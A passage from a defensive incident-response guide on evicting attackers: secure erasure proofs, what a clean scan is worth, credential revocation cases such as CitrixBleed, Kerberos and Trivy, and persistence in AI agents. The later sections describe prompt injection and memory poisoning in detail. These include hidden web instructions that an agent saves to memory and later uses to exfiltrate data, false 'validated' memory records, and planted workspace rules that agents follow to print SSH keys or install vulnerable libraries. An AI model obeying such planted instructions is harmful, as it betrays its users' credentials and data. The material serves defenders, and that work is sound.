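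Hidden storage breaks the proof because the verifier sends only enough random data to fill the device's known memory. If the device has another megabyte, an implant of up to that size can stay there while the known memory holds the random data, and the reply will still be correct. The extra space might be in a network card, a forgotten memory card or the spare blocks that a solid-state disk keeps to replace worn-out ones. An owner can work out a simple sensor's total memory from its data sheet, but few owners could be sure of the total for a firewall or a server with dozens of small processors.

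The malware could also pass the random data to another computer, which would store it and work out the reply. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that Perito and Tsudik prevent this by jamming every nearby device during the exchange. Some later protocols time the device's answers instead. A signal takes at least a millisecond to reach a computer 150 km away and return, so an answer that arrives sooner must come from somewhere closer.

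Gil-Pons and colleagues compare the protocols that followed. Some send the device a short random seed, from which it computes data to fill its memory. This saves network traffic. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs proved in 2011 that their protocol of this kind erases all of the memory, but its running time grows with the square of the memory size. Karvelas and Kiayias published a faster protocol in 2014, but it is proven to erase only 1/32 of the memory. On a 512 kB device that is 16 kB, so the proof doesn't rule out an implant in the other 496 kB.

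In 2024 Bursuc and colleagues published the first protocols with proven limits on the attacker's chance of success even when the device can contact a helper. In one example, the device has 8 kB of memory and the protocol uses 71 timed exchanges. The proof covers 90 per cent of the memory and limits the attacker's chance of passing to 1 in 1,000. The remaining 0.8 kB could still hold a very small implant.

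Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven such protocols on three microcontrollers with 138 to 440 kB of memory, with a laptop as the verifier, connected over Bluetooth. They conclude that the protocols are feasible, although a slow device may need several seconds. No protocol was best in every setting, and network speed mattered more than the earlier theory had suggested.

After a successful proof the device is empty, so *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* treats erasure as a step before installing legitimate software. Erasure also destroys the evidence, and the proof is the same whether or not the device had malware. The method suits small devices that the owner would have reimaged anyway. It would be hard to use on an Ivanti appliance, which has a large disk and several places to hide data.

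### What a negative scan is worth

How much a clean scan should reassure an owner depends on how suspicious the device was beforehand. Let *p* be the probability that the device was compromised before the scan, and *s* the scan's sensitivity, the probability that it finds the malware on a compromised device. If the scan never raises a false alarm, the probability of a compromise after a negative result is

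*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

With a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the results are:

| Probability before the scan | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 0.5% |
| 50% | about 9% |
| 90% | about 47% |

For the last figure, suppose 90 of 100 devices are compromised. The scan finds 81 of these and misses 9. The 9 it misses pass the scan, as do the 10 clean devices, so 9 of the 19 devices that pass are compromised. An appliance could belong in a group where 90% are compromised if it was exposed to the internet while attackers were exploiting its vulnerability and has since made unexplained connections.

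Suppose that a failed eviction would cost 1,000,000 dollars, as in the earlier comparison of a reimage with a new firewall, and that a reimage costs 5,000 dollars and always works. If there is still a 9 per cent chance of an implant after a negative scan, the expected loss is about 90,000 dollars, so the owner should reimage the device anyway. At 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is about the same as the cost of the reimage. A negative scan can therefore justify leaving a device alone if there was little reason to suspect it, but seldom if the suspicion was serious.

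Repeating a scan helps only to the extent that the second scan's errors are independent of the first's. If they are fully independent, two negative results reduce a 90 per cent probability of infection to about 8 per cent. But a scan that missed the malware because no pattern fits it will miss it again, so if all misses are of this kind, the probability is still 47 per cent after the second negative result. In a mixed case, the patterns can never detect 5 per cent of infections, and the other misses are independent accidents, such as a failed copy of part of memory. Two negative scans then leave a probability of about 32 per cent, and further scans cannot reduce it below 31 per cent.

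A different kind of check helps more because it tends to fail for different reasons. If the owner then reads the storage from outside the device, using a method that catches 80 per cent of infections independently of the first scan, a second negative result lowers the chance of infection from 47 per cent to about 15 per cent. Running the same scanner again is worthwhile when it has new patterns, so owners who searched for RESURGE with the 2025 rules had good reason to search again after CISA's 2026 update.

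The assumed 90 per cent sensitivity is far too high for a scanner that the malware can edit. If RESURGE has stopped the checker from counting altered files, the sensitivity may be close to zero. The formula then leaves a device that was 90 per cent likely to be compromised at about 90 per cent, however many scans come back clean.

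## Revoking the credentials and sessions the attacker holds

A device can pass all of these checks and still let the attacker in, because a server accepts a valid password or key no matter who presents it. Reimaging the device doesn't invalidate a credential if the record that makes it valid is on another machine, such as a domain controller, or if the defenders restore that record with the old configuration. In either case, the passwords that Line Viper exposed could still work on a reimaged Cisco firewall.

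Revoking a credential means making every system that accepts it refuse it. Rotating one means revoking it and issuing a replacement. If a team issues a new key without revoking the old one, an attacker who holds the old key can still use it.

### What revokes each kind of credential

| Credential | What it does | What revokes it | What may leave it working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Proves a user's identity at login | Changing it on every system where the user has used it | Reimaging the user's computer |
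| Session token | Keeps a user logged in | Ending the session on the server | Changing the password, closing the browser or patching the server |
| API key | Lets a program use a service | Deleting the key at the service that issued it | Deleting it from the program's files, or creating a second key |
| SSH key | Logs a person or program in to a server without a password | Removing the matching public key from every server that lists it | Changing the account's password |
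| Certificate | Links a name to a key, with an issuer's signature as proof | Revocation by the issuer, if the systems that receive the certificate check for it | Issuing a new certificate while the old one is still valid |
| Signing key | Vouches for logins, certificates or software | Making every system that trusts the key stop trusting it | Changing users' passwords |
| Delegated app permission | Lets an app act in a user's account at another service | Withdrawing the permission at that service | Changing the password or uninstalling the app |

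A password change can leave a session open because the server checks the password only at login. The server then gives the browser a token, which later requests carry instead of the password. Only some services end all of a user's sessions when the password changes. Some tokens are signed statements with their own expiry time, which a server accepts without looking anything up. To cancel one early, the defenders have to add it to a list of refused tokens or replace the key that signed it.

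Delegated permissions are easy to overlook. When a user allows a calendar app to read their mail, the mail service gives the app its own token, which the app can often use to get new tokens for months. An attacker who steals that token, or persuades the user to approve a malicious app, may keep access to the mailbox after the user changes the password.

### Sessions that survive a patch

NetScaler ADC and Gateway are Citrix appliances that distribute traffic to internal applications and let staff log in remotely. On 10 October 2023 Citrix disclosed a flaw, now known as CitrixBleed, that could make an appliance send parts of its memory to an outsider. That memory could include session cookies, the session tokens that a browser stores. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) reports that affiliates of the LockBit ransomware group used such cookies to open sessions without a username, password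 or multi-factor authentication token.

Citrix's update stopped the leak but did not cancel the session cookies that attackers already had. According to Security Affairs, Mandiant saw attackers steal session data before a victim patched and use it afterwards. Mandiant advised owners to isolate the appliances, upgrade them, and then end all active and persistent sessions. If they ended the sessions first, users would log in again and the unpatched appliance could leak their new tokens. SC Media reports that Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, said many organisations patched without ending sessions and that attackers got in with stolen tokens.

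Citrix disclosed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-5777, in June 2025. This time, Citrix told owners in its 17 June bulletin to end sessions after updating. CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for the European Union's institutions, repeated Citrix's advice to wait until every appliance in a pair or cluster was patched before ending sessions, since an unpatched appliance could presumably keep leaking tokens.

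Citrix's instructions covered two types of session, both used for remote desktops and applications. The security company Arctic Wolf recommended ending three more, including the AAA sessions that handle logins. The cookies that LockBit's affiliates stole in 2023 were for AAA sessions, so the longer list was safer to follow. ReliaQuest also warned that an attacker's access might continue after the user had ended the browser session, so users could not rely on logging out to remove the attacker.

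### Forged tickets and the Kerberos master key

An attacker who steals a signing key can create new logins for any user. In Windows networks that use the Kerberos protocol, a domain controller checks a user's password once and then issues a ticket. The controller protects the ticket with a key derived from the password of an account named krbtgt. Domain controllers accept any ticket they can verify with that key, without asking for the user's password again.

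The account database on a domain controller contains the krbtgt key, so the attackers in the BRICKSTORM case, who copied two such databases, probably obtained it. They could then use it to forge a "golden ticket" in the name of any user, including an administrator. Changing that user's password does not invalidate the ticket. MITRE ATT&CK's *Steal or Forge Kerberos Tickets* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, recommends resetting the krbtgt password twice.

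One reset is not enough because the account has a two-password history, as CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice (CM0050)* (2025) explains. Controllers keep the previous key so that tickets they issued just before a change continue to work. If the attacker stole key *K*₀, the resets have this effect:

| Stage | Keys the controllers accept | A ticket forged with *K*₀ |
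|---|---|---|
| After the theft | *K*₀ and the key before it | works |
| After the first reset | *K*₁ and *K*₀ | works |
| After the second reset | *K*₂ and *K*₁ | fails |

Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires waiting 10 hours between the resets, which is the default maximum lifetime of a ticket. By then legitimate tickets made with *K*₀ have expired, so the second reset interrupts fewer users. The wait also gives the new password time to reach every controller. An organisation with a longer ticket lifetime has to wait longer. CISA warns that some non-Windows computers may be unable to get new tickets until their existing ones expire, and that controllers may fail to synchronise if nobody has changed the password before.

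If the attacker still controls a domain controller between the two resets, they can copy *K*₁, which remains valid after the second. Microsoft therefore places the resets after the team has closed all back doors, and warns that resetting krbtgt alone will probably not keep out an attacker who has succeeded before. The attacker's connections should also stay cut between the resets, because a ticket forged with *K*₀ still works until the second reset.

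### Forged SAML logins

Many cloud services accept logins through SAML, a standard in which an organisation's sign-in server signs a statement that a named user has logged in. Anyone who steals the server's private signing key can forge such a statement for any user and send it directly to the service. This bypasses the sign-in server, so its password and multi-factor checks do not apply. Attackers forged logins this way in the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. The BRICKSTORM attackers also stole keys from a sign-in server, so that victim had to assume they could forge both its Kerberos tickets and its SAML logins.

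To revoke the stolen signing key, the team creates a new one on the sign-in server and removes the old certificate from every service that trusts it. A routine key change may keep both certificates valid for a time to avoid an interruption, but here that would leave the stolen key working. The team also has to end sessions already open on those services, since a forged login produces an ordinary session token. Comparing logs can reveal forged logins, because they appear in a service's log but not in the sign-in server's.

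### Why new secrets come last

During containment, the team ends active sessions and disables the accounts and keys it knows the attacker has. It creates new secrets only after removing the implants, and does so on a clean machine, because an implant can record a new password as an administrator types it. A stolen credential that can read the organisation's secret store is just as dangerous, because the attacker can use it to fetch each replacement.

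The team can disable a stolen key immediately and issue its replacement later, which stops the attacker from using the key without giving an implant a new one to steal. Systems that rely on the key will not work until the replacement arrives. The team should first replace the credentials that can read or create others, such as those for the sign-in server and the secret store. Otherwise, an attacker who still holds one can use it to get new credentials after the team has replaced the rest.

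The maintainers of Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner owned by Aqua Security, replaced their credentials too gradually in early 2026. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers steal a privileged token from Trivy's build automation |
| About 1 March | The maintainers disclose the theft and rotate credentials, but some stolen ones still work |
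| 19 March, 17:43 UTC | The attackers begin to publish versions of Trivy's tools that steal their users' credentials |
| 19 March, 20:38 UTC | The maintainers identify the attack and remove the malicious files |
| 22 March | The attackers publish two more malicious versions and make internal Aqua code public |

Microsoft (2026) also traces the March attack to access from an earlier incident that had not been fully remediated. The reason that access stayed open is less certain. Aqua Security says the rotation missed some credentials. The OSV vulnerability database's advisory, *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), adds that the maintainers took a few days to rotate the credentials and did not revoke them all at once, so the attackers "could have" used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets. Nobody has published a log showing that they did.

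BoostSecurity first reported that the maintainers had never replaced the main automation token, then corrected itself. Scheduled jobs that depended on the token failed six times in a row from 28 February and worked again on 1 March, which suggests that the maintainers did replace it. If so, the attackers must have had another way in or have stolen the replacement.

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* concludes that a team should revoke all credentials together before issuing new ones. That would have prevented both a missed revocation and a second theft, if the team's list of credentials was complete.

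Trivy's users also had to replace their own secrets. The malicious code copied passwords and keys before the normal scan ran, so users still saw the expected result. Aqua Security told them to treat every secret that an affected build could reach as stolen, including cloud, database and SSH credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Nobody can revoke a wallet's key, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet.

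### Shai-Hulud and the cost of one missed credential

Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through npm, the largest public registry of JavaScript packages. When a developer's computer or a build server installs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for credentials and sends them to the attacker. If it finds an npm publishing token, it adds itself to the packages the token's owner maintains and publishes new versions of them. Anyone who installs one of those versions may spread the worm.

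The first wave, in September 2025, infected over 500 packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). The November wave exposed about 26,300 repositories (online folders of code) on GitHub, according to Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit*. An August 2026 variant infected 1,381 versions of 444 packages, according to a count in ITPro's *‘Shai-Hulud*. The attackers had published the worm's source code in May, and copies spread before the version on GitHub disappeared, so other groups may be behind later waves.

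The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) reports 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in a May 2026 wave. The worm could use a stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and store the stolen data there. Over 2,500 repositories carried the worm's marker. The security company StepSecurity treats this count as a lower bound on the number of machines that lost credentials, because the worm used this method only when others failed.

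Some versions destroy data if a defender revokes credentials first, which is the usual order. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* describes a program that the worm installed in another May wave. It checked every 60 seconds whether GitHub still accepted the stolen token, and deleted the user's home directory if the token had been revoked. The program stopped by itself after 24 hours, but waiting that long would have left the attacker with a working token. It is better to copy the evidence, stop the program or turn the computer off, and then revoke the token from another machine.

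That wave began on 11 May with TanStack, a group of widely used JavaScript libraries, and soon reached packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and others, according to Akamai. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company believed it had rotated every affected credential, but it had missed one.

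The missed credential belonged to an automation account. Attackers first used it on 14 May, 60 hours after the worm ran, and began copying Grafana Labs' code repositories about six hours later. On 15 May they demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. The company confirmed the break-in the next day, and then took about 30 hours to rotate or suspend every credential the attackers might have reached.

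The rest of the cleanup took weeks. Grafana Labs suspended all its GitHub apps, audited 280 of them, and scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering. Engineers reviewed 2,300 proposed code changes in one critical repository. They froze non-critical changes for eight days. The internal investigation ended on 27 May and Mandiant's independent one on 18 June. Neither found that the attackers had reached customer production systems, but the attackers had copied private code and some business contact details.

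OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the worm infected two employees' devices, and that the repositories those employees could access contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI isolated the devices and accounts, ended user sessions and rotated the repositories' credentials.

Revoking the Mac signing certificate immediately could have caused macOS to block new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI apps. OpenAI therefore arranged for Apple's approval process, called notarization, to reject new apps signed with that certificate. Macs block apps without this approval by default, so OpenAI delayed the full revocation until 12 June to give users time to update. A user could still override the block and run a fake app, so OpenAI also watched for misuse and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it found any.

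### Listing what an AI agent could reach

An AI agent often needs keys for several services, and attackers have begun to collect those keys. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a worm similar to Shai-Hulud that steals API keys for nine language model providers. Shai-Hulud itself now searches 469 locations for credentials, including AI tool settings, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

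The defender's list of credentials to revoke starts with the harness. Its settings and environment variables contain some keys, and it may fetch others from a secret store. Each connected tool can also hold its own credentials that never appear in the harness. The defender then checks each service for permissions that users have granted the agent, because a grant may remain after someone deletes the matching tool. If a key can create other keys or act as another account, the defender also lists whatever those keys and accounts can reach.

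For an agent, as for other compromised systems, the access to revoke includes access that no log shows anyone using. An agent that acts through an employee's account is harder to investigate because the logs may not separate its actions from the employee's. If they don't, the defender has to review everything the account has done since the compromise.

In informal guidance for agents on its own platform, Google Cloud tells owners to remove a compromised agent's identity by deleting the runtime instance it belongs to. It also tells them to disable any service account or key that may be compromised, and to delete the account only when they are confident that this is safe. Disabling comes first because owners can reverse it if a legitimate program stops working. Google Cloud also tells owners to save the logs. They should also copy the agent's stored state before they delete the instance.

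### Checking what the agent created

Revoking an agent's keys does not undo what an attacker has done with them. If the agent could create accounts, the attacker may now have a login with no visible connection to the agent.

| Service | What to look for | Why it outlasts the agent's key |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Forwarding rules, new app permissions | The mail server goes on forwarding messages without a new login |
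| Code hosting | Access tokens, SSH keys, altered build instructions | The tokens and keys are separate credentials, and builds run with the repository's own permissions |
| Cloud platform | Accounts, keys, scheduled jobs, other agents | They have their own identities |

The defender compares everything created since the earliest likely date of compromise with the work the agent was supposed to do. Google Cloud advises looking for unfamiliar runtime instances, sessions, service accounts and agent identities, and deleting anything that an unauthorised account created. The defender then has to trace whatever those accounts created, and also check older items for changes, since an attacker can add a forwarding address to an existing rule.

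### Replacing long-lived keys with short-lived ones

A long-lived API key may work for years unless someone revokes it. A token broker gives a program a credential that lasts for minutes or hours and permits only the task at hand. Grafana Labs required each repository to use a token broker before unfreezing it. For an agent, the broker might issue a token that can read one mailbox for an hour but cannot send messages or create rules.

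A thief can use a stolen token until it expires or the defenders revoke it, whichever comes first. At Grafana Labs, 60 hours passed between the theft and the first known malicious use, so a one-hour token would have expired long before. Expiry gives less protection against an automated attack. In the AntV wave, the attackers published 637 malicious versions in 22 minutes, according to a count by the security company SafeDep quoted in The Hacker News, so a one-hour token with permission to publish all those packages would have been enough.

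Attackers can also steal a short-lived token while a program is using it. GitLab reports that in the TanStack attack, they took one from the memory of a running build. An attacker who still has an implant on an agent's server can do the same, or request new tokens from the broker as the agent would. If the broker identifies the agent by a permanent password in the agent's settings, an attacker can steal that instead, so it is safer for the platform that runs the agent to confirm the agent's identity to the broker.

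## Listing where an attacker can persist in an AI agent

New credentials protect an agent only if the attacker's instructions are gone. Otherwise the agent may use the new credentials to carry out those instructions. Restarting the agent rarely removes the instructions, because the harness reloads the same files, databases and settings.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews the AgentWorm experiment on OpenClaw, an agent framework that keeps its settings in text files. A single message could make an agent add the attacker's instructions to its start-up file. These instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials that checked for them.

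### What one session leaves for the next

Consider a support agent like one that Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Zombie Agents*. It searches the web for ways to fix technical problems and saves notes on what worked. A session goes through these steps:

1. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any saved notes that look relevant, and the user's request.
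2. The model replies with a tool call, which is text that names a tool and the inputs for it. The harness runs the tool with the agent's credentials.
3. The harness adds the result, such as the text of a web page, to the context and calls the model again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model finishes the task.
4. If the context grows too long, the harness drops the oldest part or replaces it with a summary.
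5. The agent or the harness writes a note to memory, and the harness adds the note to a search index.

Suppose the web page is a troubleshooting guide in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The model receives the page and the user's request as parts of one text, so it may mistake the instructions for part of the fix and save them in its note. The note remains after the harness discards the context.

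Days later, another user opens an unrelated ticket. The harness finds the note in the index and adds it to the new prompt. The model may then copy the ticket, which could include passwords or customer data, into a request to the attacker's server. The model itself hasn't changed, and the attacker may already have taken the page down. The log of this session shows the harmful request but not the page, so an investigator has to trace the note back to the session in which the agent wrote it.

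A claim can also gain authority when an agent saves it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which an agent's notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. It also cites an attack in which a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what inputs.

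### An inventory of the agent's state

The places to check include skills, hooks and adapters. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves.

| Place | Who can write to it | When it takes effect | What a restart does | How to inspect it |
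|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and identity files | Users, often the agent, and any program with access to the folder | At the start of a session, or when another file refers to them | Loads them again | Compare them with a reviewed version and read every change |
| Agent memory | The agent and the harness; indirectly, anyone whose text the agent reads | When a record matches the task, or in every session | Leaves it as it is | Export every record with its date and source, and read the export outside the agent |
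| Summaries | The model, when it shortens a conversation | When a long or interrupted session continues | Clears those held only in RAM | Compare them with the original conversation |
| Search indexes | The harness, or a program that adds documents | At each search | Leaves saved indexes as they are | Match each entry to a source record, then run ordinary searches and read the results |
| Plugins and skills | Their publishers, users and sometimes the agent | At start-up, or when a task calls for them | Loads them again, perhaps with an update | Compare the files with a reviewed release, and read the instructions as well as the code |
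| Tool definitions | Whoever runs the tool's server | When the agent connects to the tool | Fetches them again, perhaps changed | Save the full text that the model receives and compare it with the approved text |
| Hooks and scheduled tasks | Users, installers and any program with the user's permissions | At a set event or time | May run them | List those in the harness, the code editor and the operating system, and find out who added each |
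| Adapters and weights | Whoever trains, converts or distributes the model | When the inference endpoint loads the model | Loads the same files | Compare their hashes with a trusted release |
| The host | Administrators, and implants with enough permissions | Continuously | Clears RAM only | Examine a copy of the disk and memory on another machine |

The team should copy all this state before changing any of it, as it would with a firewall, and read the copies in a plain text editor with hidden characters and comments visible. Asking the agent to inspect its own files is risky because reading them puts the attacker's text into the model's context while the model still has its tools.

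Instruction files are easy to miss because there may be one in every project folder. Some harnesses load certain files automatically, and those files can contain instructions to read others. An inspector has to check every file in the chain.

A tool's operator can change its definition without changing anything on the agent's own computer, for example by showing a harmless description when the user approves the tool and replacing it later. Matsuoka cites a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a malicious tool's description contained instructions for the agent to read private keys and pass them to the tool as an ordinary-looking input. Users often see only part of the description, so the inspector needs the text that the model receives.

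Model files include more than weights. A chat template arranges messages into the model's input format, and an altered template can change every prompt while the weights still match their published hashes. The team should hash the templates and other settings too. Even if every hash matches, someone may have trained a backdoor into the weights before their release.

One saved instruction may exist in several places. Lin and colleagues list conversation logs, summaries, indexes, lessons drawn from past tasks and shared stores as places where copies of a deleted memory can remain. An attacker can also use one text to plant a dormant rule and another to trigger it weeks later. If the team finds and deletes only the email that triggered the rule, the rule remains and another email can trigger it again.

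Matsuoka argues that responders have to reset every one of these places, and that replacing the model is not enough. The reset differs from place to place:

- Replace weights and adapters with a known-good version, and withdraw any models derived from the bad one.
- Reinstall templates and the programs that load the model.
- Rebuild memory and search indexes from records whose provenance is known.
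- Restore instruction and identity files from signed copies kept where the agent cannot write.
- Uninstall suspect skills, plugins and hooks, rebuild the software they ran in, and replace every credential they could reach.
- Clear the current context, and quarantine the document that carried the instructions before anyone lets an agent open it again.

### How experiments on agent memory differ

Besides Zombie Agents, two experiments tested what happens after an attacker's text reaches an agent's saved state. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) planted false records of past successes. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) planted rules in the files of the commercial coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI.

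| Experiment | Models and harness | What the attacker could do | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash in a simple web agent built for the study | Publish web pages, which bait tasks led the agent to visit | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the planted instructions |
| Srivastava and He | GPT-4o in DataInterpreter, a data analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework | Supply a document containing code that the agent would run | False records among those the agent retrieved |
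| Gadgil and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code; GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in Codex | Start with a rule already in a workspace file | Sessions in which the agent followed the rule, and whether the rule remained afterwards |

The success rates are not comparable, because each experiment starts at a different point and counts something different. For example, InjecMEM, an attack covered in Lin and colleagues' survey, succeeded in 76.6 per cent of the cases in which the agent retrieved the planted memory. The rate fell to 35.6 per cent when the researchers also counted the cases in which the agent failed to retrieve it.

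### Instructions that survive truncation and summarising

The simplest agent memory is a sliding window, which keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest. An instruction injected from a web page should disappear once enough new text arrives, and in tests by Yang and colleagues, ordinary ones did. But they also wrote instructions that told the agent to revisit the attacker's page before each action. Each visit put a fresh copy in the window, so the instructions stayed there throughout 20 later, unrelated tasks.

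This method depends on the agent revisiting the page. If defenders block the page's address, new text should eventually push the last copy out of the agent's context window, although the agent may have saved another copy elsewhere. Investigators can also search the logs for a page that the agent keeps opening during unrelated work.

Summarising removed much more of the attack than truncation did. When the agent saved its history word for word, it carried out the attacker's command in about 77 per cent of later tasks. The rate fell to about 12 per cent when the agent saved written reflections on its work, and to between 3 and 15 per cent when it condensed its history into reusable experience.

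Even 12 per cent can be enough for an attacker who waits. If each task carried an independent 12 per cent chance, the probability that the agent would obey at least once in 20 tasks would be

1 − 0.88^20 ≈ 0.92.

The tasks are probably not independent, because once a summary omits the instructions, they cannot come back. The successes may therefore come mostly from runs whose summaries kept the instructions. Either way, a defender cannot assume that summarising has removed them from memory.

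Yang and colleagues also tested retrieval memory, in which the harness keeps thousands of records and fetches those closest in meaning to the current request. A search about flights would not normally return a record about shoes, so the researchers placed the instructions inside sentences on many common subjects. After 300 bait tasks, a database of 3,000 entries held about 240 copies of the instructions, and a search that returned 50 records included about 23 copies. To find such copies, an inspector can search for nearly identical text filed under unrelated subjects.

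Three warnings in the prompt, such as marking outside text and telling the model not to obey it, did little to help. The attack still succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

These results show what saved instructions can do after heavy exposure. The bait tasks steered the agent to the attacker's page, whereas a real attacker would have to wait for the agent to come across such a page. Each result is also an average of only three runs on an agent much simpler than most commercial ones.

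### False records of past successes

Some agents save an account of each successful task and imitate it when a similar task comes up. Srivastava and He exploited this with a document that looked like ordinary project notes. When the agent read the notes and ran the code in them, the code built a new memory store with 100 harmless records and 10 false ones. The false records recommended shortcuts such as skipping data checks or uploading files to an outside server, and were labeled as validated and safe.

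The researchers then ran 12 ordinary requests, such as cleaning data or writing a report. The agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (48 per cent) were false, although false records made up only 9 per cent of the store. One reason was that the harness combined the top three results from each of two searches, one for matching words and one for similar meaning, so a false record needed to rank in the top three of only one search.

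Srivastava and He counted retrieved records, not harmful actions. Their figures therefore don't establish their claim that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, because an agent can retrieve a bad example without following it. They also wrote both the false records and the test requests, so the two may overlap more than they would in normal use.

The attacker in this experiment has considerable access. The attack works only if the agent runs code that it finds in a document and the attacker knows which documents the agent will read. An attacker who can run code on the agent's host could often add a hook or an ordinary implant instead of planting false records. False records might still appeal to the attacker because they look like ordinary advice.

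Reading the records for suspicious commands may therefore not be enough. A better check is to match each supposed success to the log of the session that produced it. A record with no matching session needs an explanation, as does a group of records that all appeared at once.

### Planted rules in workspace files

Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one rule for the agent in each of three files. The rule in an automatically loaded instruction file was to add code that would print the user's private SSH key. The rule in a file of coding preferences was to install an old software library with known vulnerabilities, and the rule in a file on general behaviour was to recommend a particular credit card. The user then made an ordinary request, such as for a new search algorithm or advice on everyday spending.

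The first figure in each table cell is the share of ten single sessions in which the agent followed the rule. The second, from a separate test, is the share of ten three-session sequences that ended with the rule still in the files.

| Model | Print the private key | Install the old library | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 10% / 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
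| GPT-5.2 | 30% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 40% / 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 20% | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

An agent that refuses to follow a rule may still leave it in place. Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but the rule remained after all ten sequences. With the credit card rule, it typically warned the user and offered to delete the lines, but did not delete them. That caution is reasonable with someone else's files, but it leaves the rule for the next session, which might use a weaker model. The Codex models more often deleted the rule about the key and wrote a safety rule in its place.

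A rule can also spread to other files. In one case GPT-5.2 copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, which Codex loads at the start of every session, although it did not install the old library. Haiku 4.5 printed the key in 60 per cent of first sessions and 100 per cent of later ones. The researchers attribute the rise to code the agent wrote in the first session, which made the same code look normal in the next. An inspector who finds a planted rule therefore has to search the other instruction files and everything the agent has produced since the rule appeared.

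With ten trials per cell, the percentages are rough. A model that followed a rule 26 per cent of the time would still score zero in about one in twenty sets of ten trials. Opus 4.7 installed the library in 90 per cent of trials when the researchers ran the first session alone, and in 70 per cent when they ran the same session as the start of a sequence. Each rule was in a different file, so differences between rules may be partly or wholly due to the files.

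The experiment assumes that the attacker has already altered the file. Gadgil and colleagues tried to make the agents write such rules themselves after reading outside content, and found it difficult. This is consistent with Zombie Agents, because there the agent saved what it had read as part of its normal memory update, while editing an instruction file is more conspicuous. But an attacker may not need the agent's help, because a malicious program can edit the file directly, and users often copy instruction files that strangers share online.

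### Cases outside the laboratory

In the clearest real case, the AntV wave of the Shai-Hulud worm in May 2026 changed the settings of coding tools, according to Matsuoka. It added a hook that ran whenever Claude Code started a session, and a task that ran when the user opened the folder in Visual Studio Code. Both ran the worm's credential-stealing code again and looked for other code folders to infect. This was ordinary malware that didn't need a model to obey an instruction, so clearing the conversation or switching to a different model would not have removed it.

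Attackers have also published malicious skills. Matsuoka cites a 2026 study of 98,380 skills from two public registries that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 1 in 630. The study attributed 54.1 per cent of the malicious skills to one operator. The true share of malicious skills may be higher, because the researchers tested only those an initial screening had flagged. The registries removed all 157. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign whose skills altered agents' identity and memory files to persist. Both findings are good evidence that attackers are trying this method, but the number of malicious skills does not show how many agents loaded them.

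In July 2025 an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, contained an attacker's instructions telling the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. The attacker had used a token with excessive permissions to add them to the source code, and the release process included the change automatically. Amazon found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running, and it published a clean version. The case is strong evidence that an attacker can reach many agents through a trusted update, but not that an agent would have obeyed the instructions.

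Cisco researchers demonstrated that a malicious npm package could alter Claude Code's memory files and add a hook that ran each time the user entered a prompt. The changes persisted across projects and reboots. Anthropic closed that route in version 2.1.50. In their summary of the work, Gadgil and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, not an attack on real users.

An agent can take harmful actions even if an attacker has not changed it. In August 2025, malware in compromised versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, looked for coding agents on the victim's computer and tried to use them to search for sensitive files. Cleaning an agent's memory would not have removed this malware, because it was on the host.

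Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which dormant instructions in many agents caused large-scale destruction. Each step of such an attack has worked separately in some experiment or incident, but this does not show that an attacker can combine them. A team with limited time should therefore check hooks, skills and instruction files first, because attackers have altered them in real cases and malicious code there can run without deceiving the model. It should then read the agent's memory, where a false record takes longer to recognise.

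## Repairing an agent's memory and files

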